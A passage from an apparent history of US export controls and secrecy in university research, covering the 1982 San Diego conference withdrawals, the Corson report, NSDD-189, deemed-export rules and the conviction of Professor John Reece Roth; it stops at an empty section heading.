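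Sometimes the government kept a visitor out altogether. In the spring of 1982 the State Department tried to limit what Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, could see at Stanford. After the university protested, the department seemed to relent, but it then refused him a visa, as Ackland and Atlas reported in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (1982).

### The San Diego conference

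The biggest confrontation came in August 1982, at a San Diego meeting of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers. According to Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology*, the Commerce Department warned the organizers by telegram just before the meeting opened that some talks might violate export regulations. Defense Department officials then called speakers individually to a hotel room and asked whether the Pentagon had sponsored their work and whether they had clearance to present it. One engineer said the officials never asked for a withdrawal, but the thought of the penalties was frightening enough.

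Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers, or about a quarter. Both Physics Today and the National Academies give these figures, although one may have taken them from the other. Two other counts are lower: Ackland and Atlas reported more than 90 of some 500 soon after the meeting, and the National Academies' *Restricted Classes and Conferences*, a list covering 1982 to 1986, gives 100 of 700. The count based on 626 papers is the most exact and probably the best.

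Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official responsible for trade and security policy, said the action had averted "a significant security disaster." Four Soviet scientists were attending, and the Pentagon thought they could learn about sensors and weapons. One of the speakers it stopped, Hajime Sakai, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Massachusetts, said everything in his two papers came from open literature or his own experiment. His university did not allow research that he could not publish.

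Pentagon spokesman James Freeman told Science News that most of the papers fell under the ITAR, the export rules for military technology, and that many authors had submitted them for review only two or three weeks beforehand. The late submissions may explain the timing, but most of the withdrawn papers came from government employees or Pentagon-funded projects, so funding officers could have raised concerns much earlier. Corson, a physicist then leading a study of the problem, wrote in *What price security?* that many of the papers would apparently be cleared after all and published in the proceedings. If so, Bryen's "disaster" was an exaggeration, at least for those papers.

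The restrictions were also inconsistent. At a New Orleans conference in February 1983, an Army scientist withdrew an unclassified paper on optical fibers for missiles after the Army labeled its subject sensitive. The other speakers dropped out too, and the organizers cancelled the session. In the conference's exhibit hall, Hughes Aircraft displayed a fiber system that could be used in an Army antitank missile, and the Army never complained.

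### The Corson panel

In March 1982, five months before San Diego, the Pentagon and the National Academy of Sciences had agreed that a panel should study how much open science was helping the Soviet military. The Pentagon, the National Science Foundation and several scientific societies helped pay for the study. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired the panel, and its 1982 report is usually called the Corson report.

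Universities had an interest in the outcome and were well represented on the panel. The 19 members listed by the National Academies included the presidents of Michigan and Columbia, as well as James Killian, who as president of MIT had kept Lincoln Laboratory away from the main campus. But the panel also included Samuel Phillips, a former director of the National Security Agency, William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research, and executives from technology companies. All of them supported the recommendations, which makes it harder to dismiss the report as professors defending their own interests.

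Intelligence officials briefed the panel three times at the secret level, and six members with the highest clearances attended two further meetings. The RAND Corporation prepared a separate analysis of technology transfer to the Soviet Union, and company executives sent their views by letter.

The six members' unclassified *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) found that universities and open communication involving them were "a very small part" of a serious problem. It cited a senior intelligence official's estimate that Soviet bloc intelligence services were involved in about 70 percent of the militarily useful technology acquired from the West. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications, and only a very small share came from direct exchanges by scientists and students.

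Some Soviet visitors abused their invitations by studying subjects outside their agreed field or evading limits on their travel, and a few took part in plainly illegal activities such as intelligence drops. But the six members found no evidence that these episodes had led to significant losses. They also thought some intelligence officers misunderstood university life. Officers had treated heavy use of the library as suspicious, although most American researchers used it heavily too.

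This evidence has two weaknesses. Intelligence agencies had concentrated on the larger leaks and had not looked specifically at open communication. Even if they had, they would have found it very difficult to connect a Soviet weapon to an American seminar. The official's estimate also combined open publications with legal purchases, so it is better evidence about exchange visitors than about journal articles. Still, every serious loss that investigators had traced came through another route. That supports the panel's main claim, which compared universities with other sources. How much universities leaked in total remained uncertain.

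The panel thought the danger could grow. Like Bucy, its members worried most about practical know-how, which a visitor could learn by spending a long time in a research group. They thought work involving such know-how was becoming more common on campus, especially in microelectronics, as universities took more money from industry and moved closer to product development.

### Security by staying ahead

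Some officials wanted stricter controls to keep American discoveries from the Soviets. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment," which meant making new discoveries faster than the Soviets could use the old ones. The National Academies report argued that secrecy would slow the United States down because scientists who cannot read each other's work repeat mistakes and miss useful ideas from other fields, good students avoid subjects in which they cannot publish, and companies lose early access to results. The report credited the free circulation of information about transistors in the early 1950s with much of America's later lead in electronics.

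The panel also doubted that the Soviets could make quick use of what they read, because their weapons designers were conservative and secrecy kept researchers and designers apart. Corson conceded that openness would give adversaries new scientific findings, but he considered the risk acceptable because American industry and the military could develop new technology fast enough to stay ahead.

This argument works well when the rival is slow to turn papers into weapons. A rival whose companies and laboratories moved as quickly as America's would gain more from open research, and the United States would have less time to benefit from its head start. The panel accepted that the government should classify some university research, and it did not offer security by accomplishment as a rule for every case.

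### The gray area

The panel thought that most university research should be completely open and that a little should be classified. Between the two it saw a small "gray area," where limited restrictions might be justified without classification. Research, whether basic or applied, would belong there only if it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
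- The technology has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other friendly countries that could supply it have controls at least as secure.

The panel gave microelectronics as its example of a field where such cases might arise. Suppose that in 1982 a university group with Pentagon funding was developing a new way to etch finer circuits onto silicon chips. The work would easily meet the first criterion, because chipmakers adopted new methods quickly. It would also easily meet the second, because the chips had both civil and military uses and the group was working on a production technique.

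The third criterion is harder. According to a CIA table that Corson reproduced, the Soviets had acquired enough Western processes and equipment to meet all their military needs for microelectronics if they combined them, so the new method would have to be a real improvement on what they already had. The fourth might depend on Japan, which also had an advanced chip industry. If a Japanese laboratory knew the same method and Japan guarded it less carefully, the American research should be open, because restricting it would not keep the method from the Soviets.

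If the project met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the National Academies report would allow two restrictions in the contract. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working on the project, though a Soviet student could still enroll in any class and enter the building. It could also require researchers to send it papers when they submitted them to a journal. It would then have up to 60 days to ask for changes, which the university could refuse. The panel did not want officials to use export rules in these cases.

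Requiring all four criteria kept the gray area small in principle. But "significant" and "rapidly" are matters of judgment, and Corson worried that contracting officers would protect themselves by adding unnecessary restrictions. The government would also have a strong negotiating position, since it could cancel a contract or classify the work if the university refused its changes. By recognizing even a small gray area, the panel gave the Pentagon a respectable argument for a category of research that was neither open nor secret.

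### The Pentagon's middle category

Universities had already met such restrictions in the Pentagon's $225 million program to develop very fast integrated circuits. The program limited publication and the participation of foreign nationals, and major universities declined to join. In cryptography, the government imposed secrecy on a Wisconsin researcher's patent application in about 1978. Researchers and the government then reached a voluntary compromise that let researchers send papers to the National Security Agency for comment while submitting them for publication. The Corson panel thought this arrangement was unlikely to work in most other fields.

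On September 21, 1982, just before the Corson report appeared, Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, proposed that every new or renewed contract and grant for basic research require the researcher to submit papers to the Pentagon before publication. According to Physics Today, he stressed that the review was "for comment and not for approval." But the review would have applied to all the basic research the Pentagon funded, including work that met none of the Corson report's criteria.

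University presidents could object through a forum that the Pentagon had created in March 1982, where eight of them met with ten defense officials. DeLauer and Stanford's president, Donald Kennedy, co-chaired it. In April 1983 the forum endorsed a paper warning that tight controls over a broad range of research would be "divisive, inhibiting, and counterproductive." The paper accepted that contracts could specify controls in the gray area, as Corson had suggested. It also noted that the whole arrangement depended on researchers being willing to help keep sensitive information from spreading.

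In December 1982 Reagan ordered a study of how to control unclassified research without alarming scientists. The officials in charge wrote seven drafts, agreed on none and disbanded in February 1983. The White House's *US Technology Transfer Policy* (1983) ordered a wider review of how to stop the flow of strategic technology to communist countries, one that was to produce a presidential directive. By June 1983, *Physics Today* counted 44 separate government activities to study or carry out export controls.

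The universities became unwilling to cooperate further in 1984, when the Pentagon was considering rules that would let it hold back papers from unclassified research it considered sensitive. In April the presidents of Stanford, MIT and Caltech told the government they would refuse contracts on such terms. The threat was credible because universities had already turned down the integrated-circuit program and, a decade earlier, much larger amounts of classified work. The Pentagon gave way in October, when DeLauer told the military services that classification would be the means of controlling fundamental research on campus. A year later Reagan applied essentially the same rule to every federal agency.

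Restrictions at conferences continued after the 1984 settlement. In April 1985 the Pentagon restricted about 30 papers at another meeting of the same optical engineering society, in Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark* reported that authors could not present some at all and could present the others only if foreign citizens left the room. The researchers had agreed to prepublication review to get their Pentagon grants. Some campus teaching was also closed to foreigners. In June 1984, for example, the University of California, Los Angeles, limited a short course on metal composites to American citizens.

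The Department of Defense was also gaining new powers over unclassified information. In a March letter to the secretary of commerce, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger welcomed a recent law that let his department control sensitive technical data without classifying it (Department of Defense, 1985). He had ordered officials to review documents and mark those that export rules covered. The letter was about keeping government reports out of a public clearinghouse, so it did not directly contradict the promise to universities, but it shows that the Pentagon still wanted a category between classified and unrestricted for some information.

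### The text of NSDD-189

Reagan's directive is dated September 21, 1985. The White House announced it six days later, saying it addressed "a widespread concern" that efforts to protect technology could restrain the open exchange of science (White House 1985). The directive is barely a page long, and a few phrases account for most of its practical effect.

NSDD-189 begins by limiting its subject to "federally-funded fundamental research at colleges, universities, and laboratories." It then defines fundamental research, excluding "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization," which is close to the know-how that Bucy had wanted to control a decade earlier. Corson's difficult cases therefore remained. An official who wanted to restrict the chip-etching project could no longer place it in a gray area, but he could argue that it was production work and that the directive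 did not apply.

The background section of NSDD-189 adopts the Corson panel's finding that universities were a minor source of leaks and repeats its warning that the problem might grow as universities worked more closely with industry and government. Reagan thus based the policy partly on a judgment about the facts in 1985, which a later government could reconsider if the facts changed.

The policy starts with a commitment that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." "Products" limits the commitment to results, and "to the maximum extent possible" allows exceptions without identifying them.

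The next sentence of NSDD-189 makes classification "the mechanism for control" where national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research. This rejects the Pentagon's middle category. An agency worried about a project must either persuade an official with classification authority that the information meets the formal test or leave the project alone.

Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant, contract or cooperative agreement. A professor can then turn down secret work before she hires students for it, rather than learn of a problem the night before a conference. But agencies must also review their awards periodically for possible classification, so a project that begins in the open can still become secret.

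The last sentence of NSDD-189 forbids restrictions on "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes." "Reporting" covers papers and talks, and "conduct" naturally includes who may work on a project. An agency therefore cannot exclude Chinese or Russian students from such research unless a statute provides for it.

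### What NSDD-189 leaves out

NSDD-189 does not cover research done without federal money. Officials can seldom classify the results of such research, but other laws may still restrict them. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, for instance, the government can order a patent application kept secret even if it funded none of the research.

Visas are also a separate matter, because a consular officer who denies a Soviet engineer a visa is not restricting a particular research project. Stanford could therefore have lost Umnov's visit in the same way after 1985.

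The exception for statutes is much more important, because it leaves in place the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Administration Act, the laws behind the ITAR and the EAR. Officials had relied on these rules at San Diego. The directive also does not explain whether "provided in" a statute covers only restrictions that Congress wrote itself or also any regulation that an agency issues under a general grant of power. The narrower reading would protect far more research, but the wording does not require it.

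NSDD-189 is also weak as law. It is an instruction from a president to his own officials. It sets no penalty for agencies that ignore it and gives universities no procedure for complaining, and a professor would have great difficulty enforcing it in court. Congress can override it by passing a law. The directive describes its rule as "the policy of this Administration," and a later president can replace it without asking Congress or giving public notice. Later administrations chose to reaffirm it.

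A university has a stronger position when an agency has written the directive's rule into a regulation or contract, because the university can then cite a binding text. Otherwise, the directive is mainly useful in negotiations. If a contracting officer asks for a veto over papers, a university lawyer can show the officer the directive and ask which statute allows the veto.

### The welcome and the loophole

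Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the policy in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (Physics Today, November 1985). He wrote that it "clearly exempts" unclassified fundamental research from the restraints that Washington had been debating since the Bucy report, and he thanked the Pentagon officials who had helped end the dispute. Branscomb had himself helped bring about the policy by briefing the Corson panel.

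*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the exception for statutes a loophole through which the administration was "once again shaking the reins of control." The article relied partly on a memorandum that the White House had sent to Cabinet officers with the directive, which emphasized that agencies could still control unclassified information under laws that Congress had passed expressly for that purpose. The memorandum did not call for caution in using those powers or mention the value of open science.

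The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Branscomb had noticed the same exception. He called it a "more subtle" way out that "bears watching," and named the export laws as the likely problem. But he read the directive too broadly in thinking that it covered, in principle, open research in corporate laboratories. The text mentions laboratories, but its stated purpose is limited to federally funded research, so it would not cover work a company paid for itself.

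The Bulletin is right that the exception is broad, but calling it a "loophole" is less fair, because Reagan could not have removed it entirely. A directive cannot repeal an act of Congress, so laws such as the Atomic Energy Act would still have applied. The export laws, however, gave the executive branch wide discretion over what to control. Reagan could have ordered the Commerce and State Departments to exempt fundamental research from their regulations, and NSDD-189 contains no such order.

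San Diego is a good test of both views. Under NSDD-189, the Pentagon would have needed a statute to stop Sakai's unclassified papers on atmospheric physics, even though it had funded them and Soviet scientists were attending. The Pentagon claimed that it had one, the ITAR, which it said covered most of the withdrawn papers. The directive would have ended the informal pressure but left the legal argument about export controls unresolved.

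Branscomb foresaw that the argument would continue over the Commerce Department's export regulations. When he wrote, the department was redrafting the part that dealt with research in universities, companies and national laboratories. An interagency group had written most of the new language and had tried to follow the spirit of NSDD-189, but the regulations were not yet final.

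## Deemed exports and foreign researchers, 1985–2016

NSDD-189 left the export laws in place, and those laws cover conversations inside the United States as well as shipments abroad. After 1985, the hardest export questions for universities concerned foreign students and staff more than conferences and journals. Many questions about foreign students and staff were still easy to answer, because both sets of export regulations exclude the results of fundamental research. That exclusion did not cover the work of John Reece Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, on an Air Force drone project. He was sentenced to prison for what he shared with two graduate students and carried to China.

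### How a conversation becomes an export

In 1980, the Commerce Department told the organizers of the bubble-memory conference that conversations could be exports, though it did not yet have a settled rule on this. It wrote the modern deemed-export rule into its regulations in 1994. The rule then went into part 734, which covers the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and dates from 1996, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

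The Export Administration Act, the law behind the deemed export rule, lapsed in 2001. President George W. Bush kept the EAR in force through an emergency order that he renewed every August, according to *Presentation on Deemed Export Controls* by the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents research universities. Congress did not pass a lasting replacement for the act until 2018.

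The rule applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. A release can happen through inspection, conversation or writing, but the foreign person must learn something from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that a brief look at a machine is not necessarily a release, and that access alone to a controlled file is not one. A Chinese student who walks past a controlled etching machine has probably received no technology, but an engineer who stops to explain to the student how to build it may have exported technology to China.

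The Bureau of Industry and Security counts the release of source code, the text that programmers write, as a deemed export, but not the release of object code, the version that a computer runs. A foreign student may therefore use a compiled program even when reading its source code would require a license.

The ITAR apply much the same rules to military information, called technical data. *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (1993), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires Americans to have a license to disclose it to a foreign person by speech, sight or document, whatever the medium. The ITAR also control "defense services," which include training a foreign person to design, test or use a military item. The EAR have no general equivalent, so teaching a foreign person to operate a device can be more serious when the device is on the military list.

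Both sets of rules treat students and visiting scholars on temporary visas as foreign, but they don't treat every immigrant that way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempt naturalized citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum, and the ITAR definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) exempts nearly the same groups. If only one of two doctoral students from Shanghai has a green card, their professor may need a license to show a drawing to the other.

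### Which country counts

Many researchers have lived in several countries, and the license requirement depends on which of them the government considers. Commerce considers the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, as its *FAQs* explain. State instead considers every country where the person holds permanent residency or has ever held citizenship, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Boston College's *Key Definitions* compares the two tests for its researchers.

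An engineer who grew up as an Iranian citizen, later became a Canadian and works at an American university on a visa counts as Canadian for a Commerce item. His colleagues can probably share it with him freely. For a State item he also counts as Iranian, which normally makes a license unobtainable. In other cases, the Commerce test can be stricter. A British citizen who has recently become a permanent resident of China counts as Chinese under the EAR, even if she keeps her British passport.

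Commerce's test is easy to apply and respects a person's latest choice of country, but a foreign government could get around it by sending someone with a convenient second passport. State's test prevents this but heavily burdens people who left a country decades ago. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, State proposed counting only current citizenship and residency because experience had persuaded it that a former citizenship should not automatically turn a disclosure into an export. As of May 2025, the regulation still counted former citizenships.

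Commerce's policy was also less secure than it looked, because the regulation did not contain it until 2016. The earlier wording, which the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* reproduces, deemed a release to be an export to the foreigner's "home country or countries." The plural would have allowed a test closer to State's, but BIS had chosen the narrower reading as policy.

### What the two exclusions cover

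Section 734.8 of the EAR excludes technology or software from the regulations if it arises during, or results from, fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons."

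BIS adopted this wording in 2016. Its 2015 draft had repeated the definition from NSDD-189, which referred to basic and applied research. The bureau then decided that this distinction did not affect the outcome, which depended on whether researchers would share their results without restriction. It added mathematics at the suggestion of one of its technical advisory committees. It also extended the exclusion to software after 32 commenters objected to a draft that mentioned only technology. Some of them pointed out that scientists may write up a finding in computer language as well as in English. The law firm Holland & Knight (2016) told clients that the changes to the definitions were important but did not significantly alter the scope of the rules.

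The exclusion does not cover physical objects. Two commenters asked BIS to include them, but it refused, saying that the reasons for protecting fundamental research apply only to technology and software. A physicist who builds an unusually powerful laser on an open project can publish the design but may still need a license to ship the laser to a colleague in Beijing.

The State Department never completed a matching revision. Its *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed new definitions of public domain and fundamental research, but its 2016 rule left them out. The ITAR therefore keep an older approach, which excludes public domain information from the controls and defines public domain to include fundamental research. The current definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), still follows NSDD-189 in referring to "basic and applied research."

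The older ITAR exclusion is narrower than the EAR exclusion because it covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. The EAR have no such limit, so a company laboratory whose scientists publish freely can use their exclusion. In 1985, Lewis Branscomb of IBM wrongly read NSDD-189 as protecting open corporate research. The Commerce rule eventually protected such research for civil technology.

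University research still had a small advantage under the EAR. Before 2016 the regulation contained an express presumption that university-based research was fundamental. BIS removed the presumption from the text but maintained that it still exists. The advantage is small because the presumption fails if someone shows that the project does not meet the test.

Both the EAR and the ITAR protect ordinary teaching separately from fundamental research. The EAR exclude information that instructors release in catalog courses and the associated teaching laboratories. BIS nearly narrowed this exclusion by accident in 2015, when it borrowed the State Department's phrase about general principles "commonly taught in schools." Twenty-seven commenters warned that the phrase might not cover an advanced seminar on new material, and BIS restored the old wording. The ITAR kept the phrase, and their definition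 of technical data excludes only general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016), so a graduate course on the design of a particular missile seeker would be risky.

### Results and inputs

Neither exclusion covers the controlled technology, software or equipment that researchers use to do the research. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from the accelerator laboratory that Stanford operates, states this for both the EAR and the ITAR. The University of Mississippi gives the example of a professor whose contract allows her to publish everything and hire anyone, but who would still need a license to send controlled equipment to a collaborator abroad.

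BIS included a note on this point in its 2015 draft. Six commenters objected that the note arbitrarily narrowed the conduct of fundamental research under NSDD-189. Their argument was reasonable, since a student who may read the final paper but not the manual for the main instrument faces a restriction on the "conduct" of research. But the directive's exception for statutes weakened that argument. BIS simplified the note but kept its principle.

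Scientists constantly send each other unpublished drafts, data sets and algorithms, and a strict rule on inputs would have required them to check each one. BIS now makes an exception by treating such material as already published if the sender gives it to people doing fundamental research and intends to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. The exception does not cover a company's confidential process recipe, because the company does not intend to publish it.

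### Reviews that keep the exclusion and reviews that lose it

Sponsors often ask to see a paper before publication. Under the EAR, the effect of this review on the fundamental research exemption depends on its purpose and on what the sponsor can do afterwards.

A company may briefly hold a paper to file for a patent, or review it to check that the authors have not inadvertently disclosed confidential information that the company lent them. The researchers keep their exclusion as long as the review has no other purpose, though the lent information itself remains controlled. Scientists employed by federal agencies, or by federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, may go through their employer's normal release procedure.

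BIS classes a government sponsor's right to withhold permission to publish as a specific national security control, along with rules against showing drafts to foreigners or letting them join the project. Results under such controls stay within the EAR. A clause that only refers to the export laws, or to the government's power to classify information, does not have this effect. Berkeley Lab reduces these rules to three conditions for its staff: they must intend to publish, no sponsor or government office may have power to approve publication, and nobody may have limited the team by citizenship.

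A project can regain the exclusion. If a university agrees that the Navy may block any paper on a new sonar algorithm, a doctoral student from India may need a license to see results that her own group produced. Once the Navy has cleared a paper and the authors are free to publish it, its contents are no longer subject to the EAR, but clearance may come two years after the student needed them.

One commenter told BIS in 2015 that the government could restrict the research it funds only by classifying it. BIS called this "incorrect" because it also has authority to control unclassified technology. NSDD-189 makes an exception for statutes but leaves unclear whether this covers only restrictions that Congress wrote itself. Judging by its reply, BIS evidently thinks that regulations under a general grant of power are enough. However, its example covered only research that fails the tests in section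 734.8, for instance because the government reviews it before publication. BIS did not claim the power to control the results of research that passes those tests.

The ITAR are less precise than Commerce's rules. A university loses the exclusion if it or its researchers accept "other restrictions on publication," or if the government pays for the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply. The ITAR do not list the kinds of prepublication review that leave the exclusion intact. Eleven commenters complained that State's and Commerce's proposed standards for these reviews differed and would be hard to follow together. They asked both departments to adopt Commerce's version, but State published no revision. A cautious university lawyer will therefore look more closely at a short patent delay for research on satellites, which may fall under the ITAR, than for research on solar cells.

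### The order of the questions

A professor can work through six questions to find out whether a foreign student may see something. The order matters because an early answer often makes the later questions unnecessary.

1. Is the item controlled? Commerce and State each publish a list. For a Commerce item, the answer also depends on the student's country. If neither list covers the item in a way that affects this student, the professor can normally share it.

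2. Has someone already published it? Under the EAR, a library copy, an open conference talk or a public web page is enough. One commenter called web posting a "loophole," but BIS confirmed that published technology leaves the EAR. Some encryption software and ready-to-use files for making guns are exceptions. The ITAR list many of the same routes but require government approval for the broadest category, public release in any form.

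3. Does it arise from fundamental research? The group's own measurements may. A sponsor's design file, or a controlled instrument that the group bought, does not.

4. Do the researchers intend to publish it? They may change their minds. If a group decides to keep a promising algorithm secret and sell it, the algorithm comes under the EAR from the moment of that decision.

5. Has anyone accepted a restriction? This means reading the contract, including the regulations that it incorporates by reference.

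6. Does an exception to the license requirement apply? The ITAR, for example, let a university share unclassified technical data with a foreign person who is its full-time regular employee. The employee must live in the United States throughout the job and must not be a national of a country on State's prohibited list. The university must also warn the employee in writing not to pass the data on.

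If the last answer is no, the university needs a license before the student sees the item. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) lists the factors that matter at that point: the kind of technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the planned use. The firm also confirms that the EAR still permit collaboration on fundamental research, even with nationals of the countries that most concern the US government.

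AI laboratories raise a version of the third question about model weights, the learned numbers that let someone run a trained system.

### The dispute over laboratory equipment, 2004–2007

The distinction between results and inputs caused little trouble as long as officials took a narrow view of what a student learns from using a machine. In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general challenged that view in a report on deemed exports.

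The argument was over the word "and" in the EAR's definition of "use," which covered an item's operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS took the list literally, so a professor released "use" technology only by conveying information about all six. This rarely happened, because few students learn to overhaul and refurbish equipment such as an electron microscope. The inspector general wanted to replace "and" with "or." Instructions for operating a controlled machine would then have been enough to require a license. The report also recommended basing license requirements on a foreigner's country of birth instead of the latest citizenship or residency.

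BIS asked for public comments on both ideas in March 2005 and received about 300. Universities objected that they would have to catalogue their equipment, identify which pieces had controlled "use" technology and compare the list with the origins of everyone in the building. Much of that equipment was ordinary merchandise. COGR's presentation described the goods on Commerce's list as "primarily and inherently commercial or potentially commercial," and a student who could not use an instrument in Ohio could often use the same model in Germany or Japan. The birthplace test offended people because it would have treated a Canadian as an Iranian if she was born in Tehran and her parents left when she was two.

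The inspector general had found a real oddity, since a rule that requires all six activities leaves out a lot of useful instruction. A student who learns to maintain and repair a machine may well learn something about how to build it, but operating one teaches much less. The Bucy report had advised the government in 1976 to concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how, and a rule that covered every user of a listed instrument would have departed far from that advice.

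BIS dropped both proposals on May 31, 2006. It kept the "and" in its definition of "use" technology and continued to determine nationality by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. By then it had announced an outside panel, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin.

The committee reported in December 2007 that the existing rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it. It recommended controlling a shorter list of important technologies and easing treatment for institutions with good internal safeguards. Universities had reason to welcome these proposals, but less reason to welcome its advice to consider a person's birthplace, earlier countries of residence and past activities along with current citizenship. This approach was more flexible than the inspector general's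 test and probably better at identifying risk, but it would have required someone to investigate each student's background.

BIS kept the rule in its 2016 revision and finally wrote the nationality policy into the text. Four commenters raised problems with deemed exports, chiefly the difficulty of determining whether someone is a permanent resident of another country. BIS agreed that the comments had merit but left the issue for later.

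### The Roth case

Roth's case involved military technology and a professor who had received repeated warnings, while the dispute over equipment was about civil technology and a student's routine work. Roth's conviction was the first of its kind, according to Courthouse News.

In October 2003 the Air Force asked for proposals to develop plasma actuators, devices that create an electrically charged gas to control the flight of small military drones. Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company in which Roth owned a minority share, won the first contract in May 2004, and Roth became a consultant. Daniel Sherman, his former student and a principal of the company, told him that "6.2" funds, the Pentagon's code for applied research, would pay for the work. Judge Martin (2011) wrote for the federal appeals court in *United States v. Roth* that Roth knew this implied export controls.

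The second phase included tests in a wind tunnel and on an aircraft. Roth helped write, and signed, a subcontract acknowledging that the work was subject to export controls. The contract and subcontract also incorporated regulations that barred foreign nationals from the project. Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Sherman objected, and they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it.

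The division did not last. In about July 2005 the company, with Roth's consent, told Bonds to share his weekly reports with Dai, according to *Government's Trial Brief*, by the prosecutors Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie. That autumn the company installed a "Force Stand" in Roth's university laboratory, an instrument built for the project to measure the forces the actuators produced. Dai used it routinely. Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian graduate student, toured the laboratory during Roth's seminar in October and heard a detailed explanation of how the Force Stand worked.

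In the spring of 2006 Roth wanted Nourgostar to take over when Dai graduated. The company refused, "for obvious security reasons," and Roth replied that it had no business telling him whom to use. On May 5 he met with Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer, and asked her to seek a license for Nourgostar. At that meeting she learned that Dai had already worked on the project for a year without one. Roth told her that the subject was in the public domain. She disagreed, and three days later she sent him the contract's export clause and warned him not to disclose anything from the second phase on his coming trip to China. On May 11 she told him that the State Department prohibited such exports to both China and Iran. The company's managers also warned him the next day.

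Roth went anyway, with a printed weekly report, a laptop and a thumb drive holding project reports. The laptop contained a proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that included export-controlled information from Boeing. Nearly every page of the proposal carried a warning to that effect. In China he asked Dai to send him a draft paper with project data through a Chinese professor's e-mail account. When customs officers inspected his bags in Detroit on May 26, they found a copy of Witherspoon's warning. The FBI and Air Force investigators opened a joint investigation that month, according to *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, Kidwell's account in an Air Force history. In August 2007, more than a year into the investigation, Roth e-mailed the draft paper to Nourgostar.

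On September 3, 2008, a jury convicted Roth of one count of conspiracy, fifteen of exporting defense articles and services without a license, and one of wire fraud. The fraud charge rested on the theory that he had deprived his employer, the State of Tennessee, of his honest services. In July 2009 the trial judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

The project clearly fails under the six questions, though Roth might have prevailed on one or two points. The answer to the first question is yes, because the Munitions List includes drones designed for military purposes, their components, and the technical data for developing them. Roth objected that the planned tests would use a commercially available aircraft before any military one, but Judge Martin held that the controls cover every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone.

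Roth's claim about the public domain concerns the second question. He and Sherman had published a paper on the physics of plasma and airflow, which anyone could use. But the weekly reports contained new, unpublished measurements of particular actuator designs.

The third and fourth questions are harder to decide. Data that Bonds produced at the company could not qualify as fundamental research under the ITAR, which require the work to be done at a university. Dai's measurements at the university might have qualified. Roth was thinking about publishing the draft paper, so he could claim some intention to share results. Applied research can be fundamental, so the 6.2 funding did not settle the matter.

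The answer to the fifth question disqualifies Roth's work from the fundamental research exclusion. He had signed a subcontract with export restrictions on a government-funded project that excluded foreign nationals, and the ITAR withdraw the exclusion from federally funded research under specific access and dissemination controls. The Force Stand would have been a problem even without those terms, because it was equipment rather than a research result. The sixth question does not help Roth either, because the exemption for full-time university employees does not cover nationals of prohibited countries. He needed licenses for both students but had none.

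His appeal did not rely on the fundamental research exclusion. He argued that the data and the Force Stand were not defense articles, and that he could not have acted "willfully," as the criminal law requires, unless he knew the items were on the Munitions List. Other federal appeals courts had mostly rejected such a requirement, although one had seemed to accept it. Martin's panel held in January 2011 that a defendant need only know that his conduct is unlawful. It compared the law to one on dealing in firearms without a license. Tax offenses can require more specific knowledge because the rules are so technical that innocent people break them, but the panel thought only educated people with unusual access to military technology could export it.

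The comparison fits Roth better than it fits most professors. Explaining an instrument to a graduate student is normal academic work, and the export rules are at least as technical as parts of the tax code. Another part of the same standard protects honest professors. The trial judge had told the jury that it could not convict Roth for negligence, a mistake or conduct he believed in good faith was lawful. Witherspoon's e-mail made it very hard for Roth to claim such a belief.

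Roth also denied knowing what was in the DARPA proposal, which he had carried to China but never opened there. The panel upheld that conviction too. Officials had told him to take nothing from the second phase, the proposal used essentially the same technology, and he and Sherman had discussed the Boeing information. Although nobody in China had read the file, taking technical data out of the country is itself an export. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case later in 2011.

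## Contract clauses and publication review, 2001–2017

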